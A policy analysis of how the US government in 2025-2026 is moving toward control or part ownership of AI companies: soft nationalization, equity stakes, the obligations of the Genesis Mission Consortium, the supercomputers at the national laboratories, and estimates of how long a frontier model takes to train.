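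Two years later, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* described soft nationalization as already under way. In its likely sequence, the government first learns what the labs are doing through reports and tests, then gains a say over releases and access, and then draws the labs into classified work, with priority for chips and power. Outright seizure would come only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. Possible triggers include a model with dangerous new abilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough.

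The executive order of June 2026 belongs to the early part of this sequence. It rejected a licensing system and created a voluntary 30-day channel for AI labs to show new models to the government before release. In practice, companies had less freedom than the order suggests. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and Fortune reports that the general release in July followed what OpenAI called a green light from government leaders.

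The theory's main weakness is that it counts too many kinds of government control as nationalization. Drug companies also need permission to sell their products, and hardly anyone calls them nationalized. If a reporting rule and a government-appointed chief executive both count, almost any future would seem to confirm the prediction. Its defenders can reply that the useful test is who gets the final decision when a company and the government disagree. By that test, the government did gain some power to decide in 2026, but mostly over releases. There is much less evidence that officials decide what the companies train, whom they hire or what they research, so "nationalization" still seems too strong a word.

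Improvised control may also work badly. According to The Cairo Review, nobody had clear authority over the Anthropic restriction, and foreign customers may turn to Chinese models that Washington cannot switch off. The Cairo Review predicts that such disputes will strengthen the case for formal powers. If Congress responded, it would probably write rules for testing and release. That would be easier than creating a new company and might reduce demand for one.

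### Public shares in AI companies

The government can also buy or accept part of a company, and has done so often since January 2025. On the podcast behind the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the investment strategist Rebecca Patterson counts 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion, two of them through the Energy Department. In the best-known deal, the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It paid for the shares by converting $8.9 billion of grants, according to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*, so it needed no new money from Congress.

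OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly first raised the idea of a government stake in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* describes a plan in which OpenAI would give shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay Americans directly. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not taking part in the plan. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from early July that OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent stake. At private investors' $850 billion valuation of OpenAI, that stake would be worth about $42.5 billion.

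Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further by taking a 50 percent stake in every "systemically important" company in the industry, from AI developers to chipmakers, and paying the public an annual dividend. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so it could block decisions it thought harmful.

*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compares ways for the government to own parts of AI companies by whether they share out the gains and whether they strengthen public oversight. OpenAI's offer would mainly give the government money. Even if the shares carried votes, 5 percent would not let the government overrule anybody, and the government already has far more influence through export controls. The Sanders bill, by contrast, would give it real control. Todd Tucker, a policy researcher quoted in *Would Public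 Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), considers democratic control a stronger reason for public ownership than the money.

A 5 percent stake would be a modest way to share wealth. Sebastian Mallaby, Patterson's co-host, calculated that if the government took 5 percent of the 12 largest American AI companies, counting giants such as Apple, and divided it among citizens under 18, each would get a one-time payment of a little under $20,000. That is a nice sum, but it would not make up for a career lost to automation.

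Companies may want the government as a shareholder for their own reasons. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals for the Council on Foreign Relations, has called an OpenAI stake closer to political insurance than industrial policy, since OpenAI has not lacked private investors. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly suggests that AI firms may be seeking protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. They might also hope for help winning customers. After the government became Intel's largest shareholder, the commerce secretary reportedly called other technology executives and urged them to consider Intel's chips.

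The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier make the best objection to public shares. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government that profits from AI companies will want them to grow, even at the expense of workers, users and competitors. They point to Norway, whose public wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They say this has not made the companies greener and has held back the government's climate policy. They would instead tax data centers' energy use and have public institutions build an AI model that private companies would have to match or beat. Switzerland has built a public model, Apertus, on its public supercomputers, though it is much weaker than the leading models. The Energy Department's supercomputers could presumably support an American version.

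Supporters of public shares can answer this objection by attaching conditions to the shares. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes that any stake come with a firm rule against special treatment, under which the company would get no immunity from antitrust or liability law, no advantage in government purchasing and no exemption from safety rules. This would help, but Congress could relax the rule later, and would be more tempted to do so as the shares grew in value. The objection therefore holds up well, especially against a stake large enough to matter to the federal budget.

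The talks appear to have been unfinished in late 2026. When Wu wrote on November 5, the ways of taking a stake were still under discussion, and no completed deal with OpenAI was public. It is unclear whether the two sides moved closer over the next month. The national wealth fund that Trump ordered in February 2025 still existed only on paper in June 2026.

The law on government equity stakes is also unsettled. A lawsuit over the Intel deal argues that the government needs authorization from Congress to become part owner of a publicly traded company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a legal framework for such investments. If the courts agree with the lawsuit and Congress does not act, taking equity stakes could become much harder.

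### Public agencies modeled on the national laboratories

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. They think investors could do so because a new model loses much of its value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away similar models.

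They would split each company in two. Public agencies similar to national laboratories would develop the models under the supervision of Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the data centers, much as they run water and electricity systems, under strict price rules. The agencies could publish more about how their models work, refuse advertising and avoid duplicating expensive training runs. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and salaries would follow civil service pay scales.

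The collapse that Schneier and Sanders describe had not happened by December 2026. Anthropic's valuation when it went public suggests that investors were far from giving up, although the two could fairly reply that a high share price does not prove a business can make lasting profits.

Schneier and Sanders's pay policy is a more serious problem. They say that employees who dislike civil service salaries can leave, and many of the best researchers probably would. The national laboratories use contractors partly to avoid this problem. If models lose their value in months, an agency without its best researchers would soon own little of value. The government could avoid some of this by owning the computers and models and hiring a university or nonprofit to run the agency, as it does at Lawrence Berkeley. That would be closer to the national laboratory model than what Schneier and Sanders describe,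 but it would cost more, and Congress would have to fund it every year.

### Where the views divide

The supporters of a joint project, of ordinary contracts and of state control by other means disagree about what should happen. Their predictions also depend on six more specific points:

- Whether membership of the Genesis Mission Consortium binds anyone. If firms can promise help and then withdraw it, the consortium is a weak foundation for a joint project. Enforceable duties to share computers or models would make it a stronger one.
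- Who holds the scarce inputs. Whichever side could more easily replace what the other supplies will have the better bargaining position.
- What the government controls as a landlord. A lease might bring in little more than rent, as the contracts-only view would suggest. It might also let officials set security rules or claim computing time, which would add another lever to Cheng and Katzke's list.
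- Whether the parties stay together in a dispute. A company that can refuse a government demand and keep its other federal work is still an independent contractor. If refusal costs it access to customers or lets officials block its products, soft nationalization is a better description.
- Whether Congress will act. A chartered consortium, the Sanders bill and Schneier's public agencies all need new laws and probably a lot of public money. Research contracts and many forms of soft nationalization can go ahead under existing law, which makes them more likely in the near term.
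- Whether the COMSAT precedent fits. COMSAT had a new system to build, while AI companies already have products, customers and rivals. A charter would be more plausible if there were some expensive shared task that the companies could not do, or did not want to do, separately.

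## What the Genesis Mission Consortium binds its members to do

Joining the Genesis Mission Consortium seems to commit a company to very little. The consortium arranges meetings, working groups and introductions, while a company's binding obligations come from the separate contracts it signs. This is uncertain because neither the Energy Department nor the consortium's administrator appears to have published bylaws or a member agreement. The best evidence is the executive order that launched the mission, the department's rules for research awards and members' own accounts.

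### The executive order

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump's order of November 24, 2025, as published in the Federal Register, gives tasks to federal officials but none to companies. It compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries out the mission within his department, where he sets priorities and brings computers and data together. The order lets him delegate daily oversight to a senior political appointee, and Darío Gil does that job. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of agency heads. In practice, he can convene those agencies, but Wright controls the laboratories.

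The members' main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared computing system for research. It should give scientists the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services, federal and private datasets, AI agents that plan experiments, and links to robotic laboratories. A materials researcher might have an agent propose an alloy, simulate it on a supercomputer and send instructions to a robot that makes a sample. The order calls for AI models built for particular sciences, rather than the general-purpose frontier model that a national AGI project would build.

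Counting from the day Trump signed, the order gave Wright these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify the available computing, including what industry partners could offer |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add other organizations' data securely |
| July 22, 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments |
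| August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 | Report to the president, and again every year |

Wright only had to "seek to" meet the August target with the money available, and he probably met it. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) describes the launch of the American Science Cloud, which connects models, datasets and supercomputers across the laboratories.

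The only passage on outside partners requires Wright to set up ways for agencies to work with them, such as cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) or arrangements for using a laboratory's instruments. He must also develop standard contracts for research, data use and model sharing, and clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells the resulting inventions. Those policies must cover discoveries from experiments that AI directs, which is awkward because US patent law recognizes only human inventors. Unlike the tasks in the table, these have no deadline, and the department decides what the policies will be.

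The same passage requires outsiders who use the mission's data, models or computers to follow uniform rules on classification, privacy and export controls, and requires the department to vet them to "the highest standards". These checks cover people who enter federal systems, but not the staff who train models in a company's own data centers, whom Leopold Aschenbrenner most wanted the government to vet. The order therefore does little about the theft of model weights, which is central to his case for a national project.

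The order also has limited legal force. It depends on money from Congress and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not sue for access to the platform. The order also doesn't let officials make a company share a model. They would need a contract or a statute to do that.

### The 24 memorandums

Kratsios described the agreements of December 18, 2025 as "24 new research partnerships". They were memorandums of understanding, and the Department of Energy announced no sums, deliverables or end dates for them. The signers were:

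- AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI
- Chipmakers: AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia
- Cloud and computer companies: Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle
- Startups that apply AI to science and engineering: Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus and Radical AI
- Others: Accenture, Armada, DrivenData, Palantir and XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions

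The department said it wanted more collaborators and kept two of its public requests for information open into January 2026, one about partnerships on AI models and one about AI for national security.

OpenAI's account of its own memorandum suggests that signing committed a company to talk and to consider later agreements. The announcement's one technical condition is that anything made for the mission must be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means that it must not depend on one company's chips. That protects the department from relying on a single supplier and makes any one supplier's departure less disruptive.

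By June 2026 the Department of Energy listed 66 partner organizations, including a rare-earth mining company, an electric utility and the semiconductor industry's trade association. Of the 24 original signers, only Anthropic was missing, and the department gave no reason on the page. Wilkinson reported that Anthropic was one of 11 partners that committed AI tools and computing credits in October.

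The name missing from the web page is weak evidence that Anthropic left, since it could have been an oversight. But if Anthropic did leave, it left and came back without any public legal step, much as one would expect under a memorandum.

### Who runs the consortium and who belongs to it

The Department of Energy launched the consortium on February 9, 2026 as a single point of contact for companies, universities and laboratories. According to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the consortium publicizes funding calls, helps members find partners, handles agreements and tracks projects. Its four working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing infrastructure and robotics. Members also meet once a year and attend workshops and technology showcases.

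TechWerx administers the consortium. RTI International, a nonprofit research institute in North Carolina, manages TechWerx under a partnership intermediary agreement, a contract in which an outside body connects an agency with companies and universities. RTI's staff handle the agreements, events and subawards, which are grants that RTI passes on to others. RTI International's *Accelerating AI-Enabled Discovery to Deliver Real-World Impact* describes the consortium as a "neutral coordination mechanism". The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Public-Private Partnerships Team* (2026) describes the consortium's job more bluntly as "non-technical contract management and meeting planning".

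Technical decisions are made outside the consortium. The Department of Energy has a partnerships team with a representative from each of the 17 national laboratories. A rotating council of six people assesses proposed partnerships and matches companies with existing work. An AI company that wants to contribute a model therefore has to persuade laboratory scientists, and the other consortium members have no obvious say.

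In July 2026 the consortium had 63 members: the 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations (Department of Energy, 2026). The laboratories, plants and sites already answered to the department, almost all through their operating contracts, so membership cannot have changed much for them. Whether the consortium binds its members is an open question only for the other 41.

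The 41 included Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, which RTI International named as members that month. The department was then starting to bring in universities. Wilkinson reported in October that membership was still growing, but there appears to be no newer official count. Members do not need to own computers or AI models. For example, the academic publisher Wiley has joined. Research Information's *Wiley joins US Department of Energy’s Genesis Mission Consortium* quotes Wiley's chief executive on grounding scientific AI in peer-reviewed work.

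Partnership and consortium membership are separate. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, signed a memorandum early in 2026 and appeared on the June list of partners, but joined the consortium only in July. Its *From Partnership to Execution* (2026) describes membership as a "formal seat" in the working groups. The company plans to contribute tests of AI models on scientific tasks, technical advice, research agents, and data systems for robotics, but gives no amounts or dates.

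Membership could still be valuable. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships* reported at the launch that the working groups' subjects include model validation and rules for handling data. If the department adopts the formats and tests that a group recommends, every supplier may have to comply with them. Scale could end up helping to write tests for its own customers' models, which would give it influence over the mission but not power over other members.

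### The unpublished terms, and what the award rules suggest

Without a public member agreement, it is unclear whether members pay fees, whether they vote or only advise, and how they leave or lose their place. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been more open about the AI safety consortium it set up, which drew more than 600 letters of interest. NIST refers applicants to a consortium-wide CRADA that contains the intellectual property terms.

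The rules for Genesis research awards suggest that the consortium's unpublished membership terms impose only light duties. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), an organization need not belong to the consortium to win an award, and winning one does not make it a member. The consortium's service for finding partners is optional and open to nonmembers. Award winners apply to the Department of Energy for access to the platform and its AI models. Companies would probably have demanded exclusive benefits in return for heavy duties, and there is little sign that they got any.

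Rights to inventions and data also seem to depend on the individual project. In the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, the award winner signs a funding agreement with the department, and a second contract, the project agreement, divides intellectual property among the collaborators. A chip company could therefore have one deal with Oak Ridge and a different one with Los Alamos.

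This leaves a gap for ideas that members share in a working group before they have a project. RTI describes the groups as a way to form teams for "future project agreements". Suppose that during a meeting, engineers from two rival companies and a laboratory work out a new way to label experimental data. Unless the unpublished member agreement covers such ideas, they could later disagree about who may use or patent the method. A careful company would probably not share its most valuable research until it had signed a contract.

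A company's duties are much clearer once it takes award money. It must normally cover at least 20 percent of the cost of its own research. A first-phase project lasts nine months, and a review after six months determines whether the team can compete for a larger award. The department expects to choose only a small fraction of teams, and the other projects end. A company can also join a team without funding, but it counts toward the rules on team composition only if it makes an intellectual contribution defined in the proposal.

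The consortium could become more binding if the department started sending paid work through it. In *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, Host (2026) interviewed Nilanjan Sengupta of the consultancy Thoughtworks, who sees three layers in the mission's contracts. RTI is the intermediary. Above that is a consortium model based on "other transactions", which are flexible contracts outside most federal purchasing rules. The third layer consists of CRADAs and paid laboratory work. Sengupta says companies are investing now and expect revenue later.

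His company had not joined the mission, so he may not know the members' terms. Still, his account suggests how the consortium might bind its members more closely without a new law. If the department reserved contracts for members, those who left would lose access to them, and the department could attach conditions to staying. The rules for the first awards, however, treat members and nonmembers alike.

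### Who chooses the goals

Under the executive order, Wright proposes the mission's challenges, and Kratsios reviews them and works with other agencies to expand the list. The University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* confirms that the department published 26 challenges on February 12, 2026. They had to cover manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. Wright reviews the list every year with Kratsios and the council, and the order gives companies no part in the decision.

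According to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026), Gil said on a visit to Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that a suitable problem probably has "good data scaling laws", meaning that an AI model for it keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data. He said teams with such a problem should get more computing, data and expertise. Brookhaven's researchers showed him a model for nuclear and particle physics, built with 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's collider, and he said its results fit this pattern.

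This is a sensible way to avoid wasting computing time, but it favors fields with huge, orderly datasets. Gil accepted that some problems lack suitable data and that others need AI methods that do not exist yet. Researchers working on those problems may have to wait, however important the problems are.

The department's offices then divided the broad challenges into narrower topics. The first call for proposals covered 17 of the challenges and four needs that cut across the mission. Under advanced manufacturing, for example, a team could propose AI agents for making chemicals or AI for processing materials. Companies could suggest methods and partners, but they had to work on a topic the department had already chosen.

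Some of the work is far from what an AI company would choose for itself. GovCIO Media describes a project at Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina that uses AI to study the gases released by turning nuclear waste into glass. Better predictions could let the process run longer and cost less. The project fits the view that the partnerships are science contracts.

By July 2026, more than 15 agencies were taking part and the list had grown to 33 challenges. The newcomers included NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Homeland Security, NIST and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department. They brought work on medicine, space and national security. Homeland Security wants to find weaknesses in the software behind critical infrastructure. NIST is working with the nonprofit MITRE to test AI agents that could help protect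 power grids and water systems.

The agencies added research topics, but nothing in their announced roles gives them control over how companies train or release models. People who expect a joint national project could still point to the Defense Department's arrival, since the military has its own reasons to want powerful AI. Gil cannot give NASA orders, because the executive order leaves each agency's legal powers intact. Each agency's research also still has to fit its own mission and budget.

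### Who can direct whom

Wright can direct his department and, through contracts, the organizations that run its laboratories. The department can end a research project it funds or keep a company out of its computer systems. Nothing public suggests that it can use the consortium to stop Anthropic from leaving, lend Google's chips to a rival or make OpenAI train a particular model. The companies have no evident power over the laboratories or one another, and RTI's published duties do not include giving orders to members.

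On this evidence, the consortium binds its members to little. The unpublished agreement could contain other obligations, but probably not major ones, because several members are publicly traded and would normally have to tell shareholders about a duty to hand over assets important to their business.

A change in members' obligations would appear in a new or amended member agreement. The most important change would be a clause letting a board commit members' chips or models over a member's objection. A fixed duty to supply computing, with a penalty for leaving, would also increase members' obligations, but by less. Another executive order could not impose these terms alone, because a president needs authority from Congress to command private companies.

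An early sign might come in Wright's annual report to the president, first due on November 24, 2026. The report must describe the partnerships and any new legal authority the mission needs, but the order does not require Wright to publish it.

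## Who owns the computers and who supplies the models

The Genesis Mission Consortium gives its members few duties, so each side's bargaining power depends mostly on what it would lose if the other left. The national laboratories increasingly rely on companies for supercomputers and the frontier models their scientists use. AI companies could do without the Energy Department's computers fairly easily, but not its data and classified problems.

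Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Washington conference in May 2026 that the government would not design or build the biggest new machines, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Under some of the Energy Department's recent deals, the companies that build a machine also keep a share of its computing time.

### The four machines announced in October 2025

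In the last week of October 2025, the department announced four AI supercomputers for two laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, would get Solstice and Equinox from the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Oak Ridge would get Lux and Discovery from AMD, a competing AI chipmaker, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which assembles supercomputers.

| Machine | AI chips | Power | Payment and ownership | Computing time | Late 2026 |
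|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | About 180 MW (estimate) | Public-private partnership, terms apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | Apparently not running |
| Equinox | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | About 18 MW (estimate) | As for Solstice | Apparently unpublished | Apparently not running |
| Lux | Just over 4,000 AMD MI355X | About 6 MW for the chips alone | AMD co-invests and Oak Ridge leases | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for paying users | Running |
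| Discovery | AMD MI430X, number apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | Competitive government purchase | Presumably all for the laboratory to allocate | Due in 2028 |

The estimates for Solstice and Equinox assume 1.8 kilowatts per chip, roughly one-eighth of what Nvidia's standard eight-chip Blackwell server draws at full load. The Lux estimate uses the 1.4 kilowatts per chip reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*. Lux's other processors, networking and cooling would add to that estimate.

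### Lux, a leased machine that AMD also uses

Lux has the clearest terms of the four. Oak Ridge's head of computing, Gina Tourassi, told GovCIO Media that the laboratory is leasing the system. The laboratory operates Lux and provides the data, space, power and cooling. At the time of the announcement, Tom's Hardware understood that the companies would pay for the hardware and software and that both sides would share the computing. Both accounts can be true, because a company that leases out equipment pays for it first and recovers the money through rent. The lease suggests that AMD or a finance company still owns the chips, although the contract does not appear to be public.

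The size of AMD's contribution is unclear too. The Department of Energy puts public and private investment at more than $1 billion, but that total covers both Lux and Discovery.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects Lux to provide 3.5 million node-hours a year, equivalent to about 400 nodes running around the clock. Each node is a server with eight AI chips. Half of the node-hours go to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users. These users include AMD, which helps supply the machine. AMD uses some of its time to develop and test its products and offers some to new partners. Oak Ridge charges the department's standard rate for private work at its facilities, which normally covers the full cost.

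Other customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, about what 40 nodes provide running continuously. They can start in any month and stay for up to five years. The paid half of Lux provides 875,000 node-hours every six months, enough for five minimum-size customers, or fewer once AMD has taken its own time. The arrangement looks a lot like a small cloud business. The department's rules for strategic partnership projects forbid a laboratory to compete directly with American companies, but time on Lux is sold under the separate rules for user facilities.

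According to Lockwood's notes on Lux, the first announcement also gave Oracle's cloud service a part in the project. Oak Ridge's later description of the terms names only AMD and the department. Oracle may have dropped out, but the project went ahead.

Lux's backers first promised to have it working by early 2026, but it took longer. In May, Tourassi expected it to be operational by July. It was still under construction in July, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, and the first funded projects were due to start in October. On November 16, Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live.

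Oak Ridge now calls Lux an "SI+HPC" supercomputer. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Department of Energy's slogan, and HPC for high-performance computing. Oak Ridge previously wrote "AI" instead of "SI", and the chips are the same ones it announced in 2025.

### How this differs from an ordinary purchase

A laboratory usually buys a supercomputer by setting out what it needs and inviting companies to bid. The winner builds the machine with federal money, the government normally ends up owning it, and the laboratory decides which research projects get time on it. Discovery is one such purchase. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025), Wright says that Discovery came out of a competitive procurement, and he calls Lux the first example of a new approach to computing partnerships.

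Wright's main argument for the new approach is speed. He told the May conference that the department skips the long process and says "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government". Lux was running about a year after the announcement. Discovery is due to arrive in 2028, according to MeriTalk, and to start operating in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware.

The comparison overstates the new approach's advantage. AMD was already selling the chips in Lux, while Discovery will use a later generation and will be far more powerful than Frontier, Oak Ridge's existing flagship. Even if the department had skipped the competition, much of the wait for Discovery would probably have remained. A partnership can get existing products into a laboratory quickly, but whether it could speed up the development of a new chip is much less clear.

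Skipping the competition also means that the laboratory cannot compare prices from several bidders, and that there are no losing bidders with a reason to complain about a bad deal. With Lux, outsiders cannot easily tell whether half of the machine is a fair return for the rent, electricity and staff that Oak Ridge provides. AMD also gets a customer that other buyers respect and demanding users who can help it improve its software, which could be worth a lot to a company trying to catch up with Nvidia.

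The department still uses more conventional arrangements. HPE will build two machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to NNSA (2026). The laboratory is helping to design them. The computer maker Dell and the department hope to deliver another supercomputer by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission*. This is probably Doudna, which Dell was already building for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

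### Solstice and Equinox

Solstice would be by far the largest of the new machines, with about 25 times as many AI chips as Lux. Its funding is also the least publicly documented. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes a partnership between the department, the laboratory, Nvidia and Oracle. Nvidia (2025) calls the 100,000 chips a "US investment", which suggests that the federal government is paying for at least some of them. Neither company nor the laboratory appears to have published the machine's price, who will own it or how its computing time will be divided.

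The missing terms matter a great deal because Solstice is so large. If it followed the same rule as Lux, companies could buy time on the equivalent of 50,000 chips, about 12 times as many as Lux has in total and enough for a company to do serious AI development. If the department instead kept all of Solstice for its own researchers, it could claim much more credibly to have computing power of its own.

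Argonne said construction would start immediately and the partnership would give researchers other AI computing in the meantime. Argonne was also installing three smaller AI systems through an older partnership with Nvidia, HPE and the technology supplier World Wide Technology. In May 2026 Nvidia was still helping to build Solstice and Equinox. Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live in November, so probably neither Solstice nor Equinox was in full operation by then.

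### How frontier models reach the laboratories

Laboratory scientists get frontier models in two main ways. A company can install a model on a government computer, or it can host the model on its own or a cloud provider's servers and let scientists use it over a network.

OpenAI's reasoning models run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the laboratory moved to a classified network in 2025. Researchers from the weapons laboratories can ask a model about their work without sending anything to OpenAI. The government controls the machine that stores the weights, but OpenAI presumably still owns the weights and licenses their use. OpenAI could not cut the scientists off by closing an account, and would have to rely on its contract to make the laboratory delete the copy.

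This arrangement is closer to a government-led project, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's workshop defined it, than most of the mission's other arrangements are. But Los Alamos probably has to accept limits on how it uses its copy, and the government did not decide how or when OpenAI trained the model. A copy also loses value quickly as better models come out, so OpenAI would lose little leverage by leaving an old model at Los Alamos, since it could still withhold the next one.

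Lawrence Livermore took the second and more common route, which is to use a hosted model. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that about 10,000 of the laboratory's scientists and staff would be able to use its model Claude. Google's offer to all 17 laboratories is similar. Its tools, such as AI co-scientist, an agent that proposes research hypotheses, run on Google's cloud. The company or its cloud provider holds the weights of a hosted model and could technically end access within minutes. The government can also stop using a company's models, as it did when it withdrew Anthropic's tools in 2026.

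Losing one hosted model would mostly be an inconvenience for an ordinary user. A chemist who uses Claude to write analysis software could switch to a rival model in a day or so. Replacing a model in an automated laboratory would take longer because staff would have to check that the new one ran the experiments safely. Replacing one used for classified work would take longer still because a new model needs security approval before anyone can install it.

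### The models that the laboratories build

The department is also paying its laboratories to build their own models, mainly through the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which Argonne leads. Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the consortium received $30 million in December 2025 to develop self-improving AI models for several fields of science and engineering. Four laboratories shared another $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host the models.

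This consortium is a funded research project with a product to deliver, and it has little in common with the Genesis Mission Consortium. The laboratories should control the weights of any model they train from scratch. If they adapt a company's model, their rights will depend on the license.

In 2025 Congress gave the department $150 million for steps toward self-improving scientific models, mainly to clean and prepare data. This work is much more modest than the feedback loop in AI research that "self-improving" brings to mind and that worries people who expect superintelligence. Gil told the House Science Committee that data is "the heart of the equation" and that his staff would have to work through it field by field. He thinks this would let AI do for physics and chemistry what it has done for language and computer code.

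The budget also shows that these models are not meant to compete with Claude or GPT. Training a model with 10^26 operations, a size discussed below, would take about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $93 million, three times the consortium's award. The laboratories don't pay commercial prices for their time on government machines, but the award also has to cover staff and data.

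The specialized models could still be harder to replace. Several companies sell a good general-purpose model, but far fewer organizations have the decades of data from particle collisions or weapons tests needed to build a specialized one. Companies that want to sell AI for science therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the laboratories, even if their own computers are much better.

### What joint work has produced so far

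The gains from joint work range from very large to small, depending on what the partners measured. AMD reports that researchers used Frontier to cut an analysis of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute. That speedup of more than 10,000 times is at the top of the range that Gil described to Congress. StorageReview, which relays the result, doesn't say what computer the researchers used before, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from better methods rather than a far larger machine. Faster analysis also doesn't reduce the time needed to grow the plants. If a study needs three months of growth and a week of analysis, removing the week shortens it by about 7 percent.

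OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State estimated a smaller gain on a more ordinary task. In February 2026, they released DraftNEPABench, a test in which AI coding agents draft sections of the environmental reviews that federal law requires for many large projects. With help from specialists in such reviews, they put the possible reduction in drafting time at up to 15 percent. Drafting is only one part of getting a permit, but this estimate is probably a better guide than the plant study to what a typical office at the department would gain in the near term.

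Both studies are consistent with the view that companies and laboratories need each other for particular jobs. AMD supplied chips, and Oak Ridge had the machine and the scientific users. OpenAI supplied a model, and the laboratory knew what a good environmental review looks like. Neither project required the partners to share ownership of anything important.

### Could the laboratories train a frontier model themselves?

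In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A machine with 100,000 current chips could perform that many operations quickly.

The training time is the number of operations divided by the machine's useful speed:

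time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves, and 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a well-run project. A Blackwell chip can theoretically do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips would do 100,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 9 × 10^19, operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days. With 10,000 chips, it would take ten times as long, a little over four months.

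Less precise 8-bit numbers roughly double the speed, if the developers can keep the training stable. The same calculation for the three machines that use existing chips gives:

| Machine | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice (100,000 chips) | 13 days | 6 days |
| Equinox (10,000 chips) | 129 days | 64 days |
| Lux (4,000 chips) | 289 days | 145 days |

The times for Lux apply only if one project has the entire machine, which would break the agreement with AMD. With 8-bit numbers, the run would need about 1.74 million node-hours. That is nearly all of the 1.75 million the Genesis Mission gets each year, and would leave little for the projects that share was meant to serve.

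The speeds in announcements can overstate what these machines can do. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives Solstice and Equinox a combined 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second. That is 20 × 10^15 per chip, nearly nine times the figure used above. The higher figure is for very low-precision arithmetic and applies only if the chips can skip some of the work. Using it in the formula without accounting for utilization would give a time of 14 hours to train the model on Solstice.

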